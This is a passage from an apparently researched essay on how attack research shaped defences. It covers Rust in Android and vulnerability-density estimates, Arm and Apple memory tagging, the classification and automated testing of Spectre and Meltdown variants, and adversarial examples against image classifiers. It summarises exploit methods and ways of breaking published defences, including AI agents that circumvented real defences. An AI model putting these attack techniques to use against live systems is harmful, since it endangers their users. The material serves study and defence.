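Google cautions that this correlation doesn't prove causation, since it also improved its testing tools and hardened its memory allocator over the same years. It still gives Rust and other memory-safe languages much of the credit because other projects adopted similar tools without seeing a comparable shift. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. In 2022, memory errors made up 36% of all vulnerabilities but 86% of those with the highest severity rating.

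Rust also seems to have made developers faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. For medium and large changes, developers withdrew Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code. Vander Stoep compared only Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, which at least partly addresses the concern that better programmers choose Rust. But Rust may also tend to go into new, well-separated components, where any change would be easier to review than one in old, tightly connected C++ code.

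### How much safer is the Rust code?

The headline claim is that Rust reduced the density of memory vulnerabilities more than a thousandfold. By late 2025 Android had roughly 5 million lines of Rust and one known memory vulnerability in them, a buffer overflow in an image library that Google caught before release. For C and C++, Google's historical figure is about 1,000 per million lines. So:

- Rust: 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines
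- C and C++: about 1,000 per million lines
- Ratio: 1,000 ÷ 0.2 = 5,000

A density based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate, observing one is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6. At the upper end, the density would be 1.1 per million lines, and the old density would be about 900 times higher. The small count matters less than it might seem, because at the old density 5 million lines would have contained about 5,000 vulnerabilities.

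The C and C++ figure is a bigger problem. In 2022 Google gave it as the density in "many" components, naming media, Bluetooth and NFC. These components handle complicated data from untrusted sources, so they have more bugs and more people looking for them. The average for all of Android's C and C++ could be much lower.

New code normally has the highest density of vulnerabilities, so the Rust result is more impressive because the code is young. But researchers have also had less time to find its vulnerabilities. Google's simulation assumes that vulnerabilities survive for 2.5 years on average and that the number remaining decays exponentially, so the share found after t years is 1 − e^(−t/2.5). Android had 1.5 million lines of Rust in 2022, which suggests an average age of around two years by 2025. By then researchers should have found about 55% of the vulnerabilities. Google's 3.4-fold figure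 implies a slower decay, with an average lifetime of about 4.1 years, which lowers the share found to 39%. Correcting for the code's age would multiply the Rust density by roughly 2 or 2.5.

Even if all of these doubts are justified and the true C and C++ average is also ten times lower than Google's figure (an arbitrary but fairly harsh guess), C and C++ would have about 100 vulnerabilities per million lines and Rust about 2.9, a ratio of about 35. The data therefore support the claim of a very large improvement much better than they support any particular number. However, Google is reporting on its own decision, and its posts don't include the component-by-component counts that an outsider would need to check the data.

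The count has probably grown since. In December 2025, a month after Vander Stoep's post, OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) recorded a flaw in an unsafe operation in the Rust version of Binder, the part of the Linux kernel through which Android programs exchange messages. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, said this was the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel. He said the flaw could only cause a crash, although OSV rates its severity as high. He also pointed to 159 CVEs for the kernel's C code on the same day, but this is weak evidence about the relative rates because the kernel contains far more C than Rust.

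Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434* describes a later flaw in the same driver, classed as a gap between the time of a check and the time of use. Schell's team exploited the same kind of flaw in Multics. If both Binder flaws belong in the Android count, the density rises to about 0.6 per million lines, within the range above.

Mitigations were still useful. The image library's overflow was in unsafe Rust, and Android's memory allocator made it unexploitable by surrounding large blocks of memory with areas the program cannot access. The overflow ran into one of these areas and crashed the program instead of corrupting anything.

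### Memory tagging

Billions of lines of C and C++ remain in use, and hardware can protect some of them without a rewrite. In 2019 the chip designer Arm published the Memory Tagging Extension, which gives each block of memory a secret tag and requires any pointer to the block to carry the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so the processor detects a mismatch and stops an overflow into the next block. When the system reuses a block, it changes the tag, so a stale pointer no longer works.

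Apple considered the original design too weak a defence. In one mode, the processor reported a mismatch only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. The design also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. And the tags had to stay secret, but researchers showed that an attacker could learn them on Google's Pixel phones from the side effects of speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before knowing whether it needs them.

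Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, announced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17, was a response to these problems. It checks every tagged access immediately, uses an allocator that keeps different types of data apart, and includes protections against leaking the tags. It covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. An internal team attacked the design from 2020 to 2025. They first tried to adapt old spyware exploits and then, because real attackers would adapt too, tried recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive the new protections. Apple reports that it could not make any of the old exploits work, even after replacing the bugs that failed with new ones.

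In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of a Mac's kernel with this protection switched on. It is a data-only attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. The team found the two underlying bugs on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1, with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, Apple had fixed the flaws by the release of macOS 26.6.

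This is consistent with Apple's promise to make exploits far more expensive, which was aimed mainly at spyware on iPhones, but it raises doubts about how expensive they will remain. The system is still a mitigation, though an unusually strong one. Each tag covers a whole block, for instance, so the system doesn't detect an overflow from one part of a block into another.

A research design called CHERI comes closer to enforcing the rule itself. Every pointer carries the limits of the memory it may access, and the hardware stops programs from forging pointers. But Jacobs and colleagues found that CHERI needs additions to handle stale pointers, and that a program that confuses two types of data may still use a genuine pointer for the wrong purpose.

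### What the exploit papers contributed

Java, which checks array bounds and releases memory automatically, came out in 1995, well before most of the attacks described here, so the idea of a safe language did not come from them. Szekeres and colleagues called rewriting programs in such languages the most obvious solution, but dismissed it as unrealistic because there was too much C and C++ code and some programs needed low-level control. Rust later provided safety in a language suitable for writing the low-level parts of an operating system, which Java was not.

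The papers showed that the cheaper options were not enough. If non-executable memory had ended the attacks, few companies would have paid to retrain their programmers. The papers also led directly to better mitigations, since Apple designed its memory tagging around published attacks and tested it on real exploits.

The record of ordinary bugs, though, seems to have mattered more than the exploit techniques in Android's change of programming language. Google says it changed course because memory vulnerabilities were becoming more costly and complex to manage. The record also showed when each bug had entered the code. From this, Google learned that bugs are concentrated in new code, so it could get most of the benefit without rewriting existing code.

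Rewriting may be getting cheaper too. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that translates whole C programs into Rust and tries to minimise the unsafe blocks in the result. Owners of old code can instead keep the C and stack several defences on top of it. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) points out that they have had little evidence about which option costs less, because researchers have rarely compared such stacks with Rust.

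## Speculative execution: classifying variants, then testing processors against a rule

A program can follow every memory-safety rule and still leak its data, because a processor sometimes runs instructions that the program never reaches. The processor discards the results, but running the instructions leaves traces that an attacker can measure. Researchers published the first two attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. Within a year others had sorted the variants by cause, and by 2020 researchers had precisely defined what it means for a processor not to leak. The definition led to tools that find leaks automatically, but modern processors still don't meet a strict version of it.

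### Leaks from discarded work

A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor predicts the step from what happened before and continues along the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. This saves the waiting time when the prediction is correct. Otherwise, the processor cancels the work and restores the program's data, so the program still gets the right answer.

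The processor doesn't restore its cache, a small memory that holds copies of recently used data. Cached data loads faster than data in main memory, so anyone who can time how long a piece of data takes to load can find out whether the cancelled instructions used it.

The standard example is three lines long:

```
if (y < size_A)
    x = A[y]
    temp = B[x * 64]
```

The first line is a bounds check that makes sure position y lies inside the list A. An attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then supplies one that is too large. While the processor waits for the size of A, it runs the next two lines. It reads a secret stored beyond the end of A, and then loads a part of B whose position depends on the secret. When the check fails, the processor cancels both steps, but that part of B stays in the cache. The attacker times loads from B,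 finds the fast one and works out the secret from its position.

This is a Spectre attack, which starts from a wrong prediction. The victim program has permission to read the secret but would not have read it without that prediction. In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program tries to read memory it has no permission to access, such as the operating system kernel's. The processor reports an error, but on a vulnerable chip it does so only after later instructions have used the forbidden value and left a trace in the cache.

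*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) points out that Meltdown and Spectre therefore need different remedies. A chip can stop Meltdown by giving later instructions a dummy value whenever a read is forbidden. Spectre involves a read that is allowed, so the chip has no failed permission check to act on.

Speculative execution attacks combined ideas that were already old. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) traces the idea of leaking information through shared hardware to a 1973 paper by Butler Lampson. By the mid-2000s researchers had extracted whole encryption keys by timing the cache, and one of them, Colin Percival, had discussed the risk of combining caches with speculative execution. Processor designers had spent decades measuring how much speculation improved speed but had almost entirely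 ignored security, even after more than ten years of published cache attacks.

### A classification with gaps in it

Researchers first numbered the attacks roughly in the order they found them, and by late 2018 there were Variants 1, 1.1, 1.2, 2, 3a and 4, along with several that had only nicknames. Canella and colleagues replaced the numbers with a tree. It first separates attacks by whether the cancelled work began with a wrong prediction or with an error. It then divides the errors by type and the predictions by the part of the processor that made them. One predictor predicts whether a program will take a branch, another where a jump will lead, another where a function will return to, and another whether a load depends on an earlier write.

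The tree then asks how the attacker trained the predictor. The training can happen inside the victim's program or in a separate one. It can use the branch under attack (or a copy at the same address), or a different branch that the predictor confuses with it. For Intel chips, this gives the following picture of three of the predictors:

| Where and how the attacker trains the predictor | Branch taken or not | Jump destination | Return address |
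|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's program, same branch | Known | **New** | Known |
| Victim's program, different branch | **New** | Known | Known |
| Separate program, same address | **New** | Known | Known |
| Separate program, different address | **New** | Known | Known |

Canella and colleagues tried the four attacks marked as new, which nobody had demonstrated before, and all four worked. On the Meltdown side of the tree, they tested kinds of error that earlier work had neglected and found two new attacks. One read memory that a program had locked using a feature of Intel server chips called protection keys. The other got past a bounds check built into the hardware and was the first demonstration of a Meltdown-type leak on AMD chips.

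Other gaps in the classification yielded no working attacks. Division by zero, misaligned data and several other errors produced no leak, and the researchers could not train AMD's or Arm's jump predictor using a different branch. These failures are a good sign for the classification because they show that its predictions could be proved wrong.

Unlike a plain list of the known attacks, the tree could show what was missing, because its branches correspond to parts of the processor, which exist whether or not anyone has attacked them. The seven types of SQL injection, by contrast, came from techniques that people had already seen.

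The tree also showed that "Spectre Variant 1.2" was misnamed. The attack lets cancelled instructions overwrite read-only data, and it is a form of Meltdown because it starts with an error. A designer who trusted the name would have looked for the fix in the wrong part of the chip. *Triosecuris* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence, still classifies Spectre attacks by predictor, as the tree does.

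One of the tree's predictions took more than six years to prove important. Processor makers had responded to Spectre by isolating the predictors, so that an attacker's program could not train the kernel's predictions. Canella and colleagues warned that an attacker might get round this by making the victim's own code do the training, though they expected such attacks to be fairly weak because the attacker could not freely choose where the victim would jump.

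In May 2025 VUSec, the security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, published *Training Solo*, a systematic study of this kind of attack. The attacks defeat even perfect isolation between programs and the kernel, and one version read kernel memory on Intel chips at up to 17 kilobytes per second. The classification had identified this kind of attack but understated the threat it posed.

Canella and colleagues also tested the defences in use. Many blocked only one way of reading the traces. Browser makers, for instance, gave web pages a less precise clock, but other researchers found many ways to build a new one. Intel and Arm had recommended placing a barrier after a bounds check to stop speculation, but the team could still leak data past it through the cache that stores address translations. Several Meltdown-type attacks still worked on fully patched machines, because the patches stopped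 only those that crossed between privilege levels.

Meanwhile, Linux kernel developers were protecting vulnerable bounds checks one at a time. In April 2018 their search tool reported 736 candidates, but they had protected only about 15 places. By version 5.0, released in 2019, they had protected around 120, and the number was still rising. They had also removed the protection from 13 places, which suggests that even the developers were unsure what needed fixing.

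### A rule for what may leak

In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) described what a processor may reveal, rather than describing attacks. Their contracts specify what an attacker may learn from each instruction a program runs. Programmers must keep secrets out of that information, and the processor must not reveal anything more.

Let p be a program and σ the contents of memory and registers when it starts, secrets included. Let C(p, σ) be the contract trace, the sequence of everything the contract allows an attacker to learn from the run. Let H(p, σ) be the hardware trace, everything the attacker can really observe, such as the state of the cache after each step. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every pair of starting states σ and σ′:

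C(p, σ) = C(p, σ′) ⟹ H(p, σ) = H(p, σ′)

In words, if two runs look the same according to the contract, they must also look the same to the attacker.

In the bounds-check example, list A has four entries and an attacker asks for position 6. Suppose the memory at that position holds a secret, which is 0 in σ and 1 in σ′, and that σ and σ′ are otherwise identical. A strict contract reveals the program's path and the addresses it accesses, but only for instructions that the program actually reaches.

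1. In both runs the check fails and the program skips the two loads. The contract traces are equal.
2. A processor that predicts success loads position 6 of A in both runs. It then loads position 0 of B in the first run and position 64 in the second.
3. The cache ends up in a different state in each run, so the hardware traces differ and the processor violates the contract.

Other contracts divide the work differently:

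| Contract | What it allows an attacker to learn | What follows for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Path and addresses, for instructions the program really reaches | The processor must hide the secret |
| Speculative | The same, and also path and addresses on wrongly predicted branches | The contract traces differ, so the programmer must prevent the leak |
| Loaded-value | Path, addresses and every value loaded, for instructions the program really reaches | The program never really loads the secret, so the processor must hide it |

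The strict and loaded-value contracts differ when a program handles a secret legitimately. Encryption software has to load its key, and the loaded-value contract then allows a processor to leak that key through speculation.

Guarnieri and colleagues proved, for a simplified processor, that several proposed hardware defences satisfy the loaded-value contract but not the strict one. On such hardware, a browser could safely confine a web page's code with ordinary bounds checks, but encryption software would still need extra protection. A simple processor that does not speculate satisfies even the strict contract.

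A contract is a specification, so it would also apply to a predictor that nobody has designed yet. The exploits had more influence here than in SQL injection or memory safety, where the idea behind the fix was older than most of the attacks. The speculation contracts came two years after Spectre, in response to it. But computer scientists already used the same kind of comparison between two runs, under the name noninterference, to define what it means for a program to keep a secret.

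### Searching for violations automatically

Outsiders cannot prove that a commercial processor satisfies a contract, because its maker keeps most of the design secret. They can look for a counterexample, however. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, built a tool that does this in four steps:

1. It generates a short random program, at first only about eight instructions long, and a set of random inputs.
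2. It runs the program on each input in a software emulator and records the contract trace.
3. It runs the same program and inputs on the real processor and measures which parts of the cache the program affected.
4. It looks for two inputs with equal contract traces but different cache measurements.

The tool contains no description of Spectre and no model of the chip's internal design. When the researchers tested an Intel chip against the strict contract, Revizor still found the bounds-check form of Spectre in just under five minutes on average. It took 73 minutes to find another form, in which a load runs ahead of an earlier write to the same location and reads the old value. The search is feasible despite the number of possible programs because a leak of this kind shows up in many of them and the tool needs to find only one.

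The researchers could then relax the contract to permit the leaks they already knew about and search for others. They found new variants in which the time a division takes affects the cache, though existing defences happened to stop them. Revizor also found a previously documented leak on a newer Intel chip that had a hardware fix for a related one. It showed that cancelled writes can alter the cache, contrary to an assumption behind two proposed defences.

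As with a tiger team, a Revizor test that finds nothing does not show that the system is secure. In some set-ups, Revizor ran for 24 hours without detecting a violation, but it observed only a single cache and could not yet handle the memory errors that set off the original Meltdown attack.

The tool's successor handles such errors and tests the barriers between programs, the kernel and virtual machines (simulated computers that cloud companies rent out). In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) ran almost 30 million random programs on six Intel and AMD chips, which took 88 machine-days. They detected all six known leaks that their set-up could have exposed and reproduced six known flaws in patches. They also found four new leaks, with only two false alarms.

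Two of the new leaks, both on a recent AMD chip, were potentially serious. One allowed a virtual machine to read data that another had recently used, and the other allowed an ordinary program to read roughly the last 32 values written to memory, including those written by the kernel. AMD has published mitigations for both. The other two leaks exposed settings of little use to an attacker. AMD does not plan to fix them, although it had claimed that its chips were immune to leaks of that type.

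### Meltdown mostly closed, Spectre still open

The industry dealt with the original Meltdown attack years ago, though not with every speculative-execution attack. Operating systems first hid the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, and later chips removed the flaw, which AMD's processors never had. When Canella and colleagues switched off the software protection on one of Intel's repaired chips, they could no longer leak anything. Randal thinks Meltdown-type leaks can be prevented with a reasonably small loss of speed, and notes that Arm has formally proved some of its designs free of them.

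The wider Meltdown class is not completely closed. Both serious AMD leaks from the 2025 tests involve instructions that cause an error, as Meltdown does, although the researchers did not know the root cause when they wrote. The leaks look like exceptions to a rule that chips mostly enforce.

For Spectre there has been no comparable repair. The clearest example is the series of defences for AMD chips against attacks on jumps and returns, which Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, set out:

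| Defence | What researchers then found |
|---|---|
| Put a barrier before each jump whose destination can vary | The barrier was not enough |
| Replace those jumps with return instructions that lead speculation to a harmless place | The returns could be made to follow false predictions too |
| Send all returns through one location and clear the jump predictor's record of it | An attacker could corrupt the separate predictor used for returns |
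| Put a harmless prediction in that predictor immediately before each return | An attacker could corrupt it again before the return used it |

The last entry is the attack that Trujillo and Yan of MIT made public in August 2026. They noticed that most current Spectre defences clean or isolate a predictor and use it later, on the assumption that nothing interferes in between. But an ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel at almost any point. If the interrupt arrives between the two steps, the processor runs the kernel's interrupt-handling code, and the attacker can make that code corrupt the prediction again. On the AMD chip they attacked, the gap between the steps was only six bytes of instructions.

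Their exploit read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy, on a machine with the default defences on. It located the file that holds the system's scrambled passwords in five of ten attempts, and the search took 18 minutes on average. However, the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, and the full exploit worked only on one older generation of AMD chips. On Intel chips, the researchers caused wrong predictions in the kernel but did not build a complete attack.

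AMD chose to fix the problem through the Linux kernel, which now contains a fix, according to The Hacker News. Intel confirmed the behaviour but did not think a fix was required, because practical exploitation "depends on many factors". Arm said the attack fell under a type of leakage that it does not actively protect against. Cleaning the predictor a second time, after the interruption, should work on AMD chips but could make things worse on older Intel chips, because it would leave the predictor in the same state every time and make its mistakes easier to predict.

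Intel has had a similar series of problems. After *Training Solo*, Intel created a new instruction that stops earlier branches from influencing later predictions. Trujillo and Yan also describe Branch Privilege Injection, an attack that exploits a delay in how Intel chips update their predictors to get past the isolation between programs and the kernel.

VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* presented another attack in September 2026. Browsers and some other programs translate code into machine instructions as they run, and later reuse the memory that held them. The paper showed that a processor can keep a prediction based on the old code after new code has replaced it. The processor may then jump speculatively into the middle of the new code and skip a safety check. This is the speculative counterpart of a use-after-free. The exploit read 8 bytes per second from the Linux kernel on modern Intel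 chips, despite all the enabled defences.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that a new Spectre v2 variant affects chips from all three companies. The hardware makers replied that their chips already offer a way to clear old predictions and that software should use it. Linux developers and Oracle have since added their own mitigations.

### How much a fix would cost

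Switching off speculation would end the Spectre class at once, but it would make computers much slower. Canella and colleagues collected these estimates of the slowdown from different defences:

| Defence | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|
| Hide the kernel's memory (against Meltdown) | 0–2.6% |
| Replace variable jumps with returns | 5–10% |
| Stop less privileged code from influencing the kernel's predictions (early version) | 20–30% |
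| Neutralise loads on wrongly predicted paths | 29–36.4% |
| Put a barrier at every branch | 62–74.8% |

The figures date from 2018 and 2019 and come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be a measurement artefact. With the default defences on, Linux ran 7–16% slower on Intel chips and 3–4% slower on AMD chips, so customers had already given up noticeable speed for partial protection.

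Randal does not accept loss of speed as an excuse. She argues that newer proposals have tended to protect against more variants with less slowdown, while chip makers and software developers have stayed with older mitigations that are slower and weaker. Even combined, the popular mitigations stop only a small subset of the variants. She predicted that, if this continued, each new variant would add another layer of mitigation, and processors would become slower without becoming safe. Later attacks fit her prediction well, at least about safety.

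Her case depends on the newer proposals working, and several did not. *AMuLeT* (Fu, Klein and colleagues, 2025) applied Revizor's method to simulations of four hardware defences proposed between 2018 and 2024. Within three hours, it confirmed three known problems and found six new ones. Some were coding mistakes in the simulations, but others were flaws in the designs. One of the four defences had appeared to satisfy the loaded-value contract in the proof by Guarnieri and colleagues. It leaked through the cache for address translations, which the simplified processor in their proof did not include.

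Another of the four, InvisiSpec, hides speculative loads from the cache, and its designers measured a slowdown of about 22%. A manufacturer that had built it into its chips in 2019 would have accepted that slowdown for a defence that researchers later broke. Caution about adopting such designs was reasonable, but it is a weaker excuse for not testing and improving them.

The benefits of a fix are also hard for a manufacturer to measure. Canella and colleagues judged that the risk to most users was low and that the default defences were probably enough. They thought the choice was harder for data centres, where different customers' programs share the same chips. A manufacturer that slowed all its processors to protect data centres would make everyone else's computers slower too.

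So cost is probably the main reason Spectre remains open, but manufacturers also face uncertainty about whether an expensive design would work. Meltdown had neither problem, because the rule that programs may not read the kernel's memory already existed and chips only had to apply it a little earlier. To fix Spectre, a manufacturer would have to commit to a new rule and redesign some of the parts that make its processors fast. Testing a design against a contract before manufacture should at least reduce the uncertainty, and Fu and colleagues needed only an ordinary server and an afternoon to do this.

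## Adversarial examples: stronger attacks without a lasting defence

The main obstacle to fixing Spectre is the loss of processor speed. Adversarial examples have lasted for other reasons. Since 2013, researchers have had a precise statement of the problem for image classifiers, and they can search for attacks automatically. Yet researchers have broken more than thirty published defences, and the most robust classifier on the standard leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of its test images under attack.

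### A small change that alters the answer

An image classifier takes an image and gives each possible label a probability. It is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, horses and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

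Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single colour value. The usual limit ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 when colour values run from 0 to 1, which equals 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. On that second scale, an attacker may change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and may change all 3,072 values in the image by up to this much at once. The picture usually looks the same to a person afterwards.

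A classifier's robust accuracy, a measure of worst-case robustness, is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which no such δ exists. Nobody can check every δ, because with 17 options for each of 3,072 values, the number of combinations is about 3,780 digits long. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist.

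Most attacks use the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error. The attack moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and its defence except the outcome of any random choices.

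### Seven years of broken defences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On every network they studied, they could alter every image they tried so that the network misclassified it. They made one network label a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Random noise was far less effective. One network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly even when people could hardly read them through the noise. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so the flaw was not an accident of one network's training.

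Defences meant to label altered images correctly did badly, so some researchers tried to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded all of them. Two of the methods trained a network to recognise altered images, and on handwritten digits they caught at least 98% of those made without regard to the detector. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than when they ignored the detector.

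*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018. All were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, but none had been proven to. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selected thirteen from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and they circumvented all thirteen. The table gives some results from the last two studies:

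| Defence | Original result under attack | Result under a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encode each colour value as a row of ones and zeros | 50% accuracy | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% accuracy | 30% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| Keep only the largest values in each layer of the network | 13.1% accuracy | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 0.16% |
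| Add noise and reject images whose scores change suspiciously | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that over thirty peer-reviewed defences later proved ineffective. They also found 1,652 papers that seemed to be about defending against adversarial examples, so the thirty are a small, non-random sample. But Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they had initially selected, so the attackers did not simply choose easy targets.

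### Why the original tests looked convincing

The designers of these defences had usually tested them against real attacks, and the attacks had failed. They took this as evidence that few adversarial examples existed, but often the attacks had just not found them.

The first defence in the table shows how this happens. It turns a colour value of 0.66 into the row 1111110000. A slightly different value usually produces the same row, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The harmful images still exist, and Athalye and colleagues found them by replacing the encoding's abrupt steps with a smooth slope when they calculated the gradient, while still running the real encoding to check the classifier's output. For defences that make random choices, they averaged the gradient over many of them. The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack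 of this sort as "computationally impossible".

The original results showed that the direct attack was not working properly. With adversarial training, the encoding defence scored 80% against the direct attack but only 67% against images made to fool a different network. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything a less informed attacker can, so the direct attack should have lowered the score at least as much. Another sign of a faulty attack is that it sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit, since it could then replace a cat with a dog.

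By 2020 the more common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence. The defence in the last row of the table relied on a real difference between ordinary images and those produced by standard attacks. Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so a little noise can change it back. Others continue until the classifier is unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the classifier's scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which left the detector almost no difference to detect. They needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

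One defence was so complicated that its designers did not notice that its random choices made it mislabel the same unaltered image 5–10% of the time. An attacker could simply resubmit an image until it was mislabelled.

These cases show that a computer can search for δ, but someone has to decide what it should search for. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but that may no longer be true. In March 2025 Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real defences, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. Another agent broke 75% of a set of simplified defences written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. Models have improved a great deal since then.

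### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training has survived the attacks better than any of these defences. Its designers run an attack during training and teach the network to label the resulting images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested the idea in 2013 and tried it on handwritten digits. Madry and colleagues later gave it the standard form:

min over θ of the average, over all training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

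θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and L measures its error. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce the resulting error. In practice the inner part is an ordinary gradient attack, often with ten steps, which means each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way and could not refute its designers' claims. The network kept 47% accuracy against perturbations at roughly the usual size limit. Gradient attacks work properly on such a network but succeed less often.

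In software terms, adversarial training is a mitigation, and how well it works depends on the quality of the attack used in training. Combining it with either of two defences in the table gave worse results than using it alone, because those defences weakened the attacks the networks were trained against. Training against one kind of change also gives only limited protection against others.

Standard attack suites have also lasted. The best known, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no adjustment by the user. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score defended classifiers, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. A designer can no longer get a high score by choosing a weak attack, but a fixed suite isn't tailored to each defence as an adaptive attack is. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*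 (2024) describes classifiers that kept 80–90% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but were fully breakable, and notes that AutoAttack has also overestimated the robustness of some models.

### A guarantee with a radius

Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label.

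Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The system's answer cannot change as long as δ is shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01:

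- Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326
- R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because moving the image a short distance moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. If δ has length 1, the leading label's probability can fall from 99% to no lower than 63%, and the runner-up's can rise to no more than 37%. The two labels cannot tie unless δ has a length of at least 1.16.

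This is close to a principled fix, since the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, so the label may still be wrong. The system also has to estimate the probabilities from samples, which leaves a small chance of error.

The radius is smaller than it sounds because it measures the length of δ as a whole, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, a radius of 1.16 allows about 5/255 for each, which is less than the usual 8/255. For a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 values, the same radius allows less than 1/255 for each. More noise can increase the radius but also hides more of the picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that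 the method needs a lot of computation.

### The scores and what they cost

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found on RobustBench was 75.28%. It belongs to a classifier by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who also reported records on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of picture, and on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The table compares these records with accuracy on unaltered images:

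| Test | Limit on each value | Robust accuracy, 2024 record | Unaltered images: average of the ten most robust models | Unaltered images: best model of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.65% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 74.87% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 77.94% | 91.00% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95–96% for ordinarily trained networks of a similar design. This gap of about two percentage points understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust network also learned from hundreds of millions of artificial images that the ordinary ones did not have. The robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary classifier, but partly because the two differ in design.

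Amini and colleagues achieved the last small gain in robust accuracy by taking an existing classifier that scored 73.71% and adding a step that replaces values close to their average with the average itself. The gradient for those values is zero, a property shared with several of the broken defences, so the added 1.57 points are less certain than the original 73.71%.

### Why progress slowed

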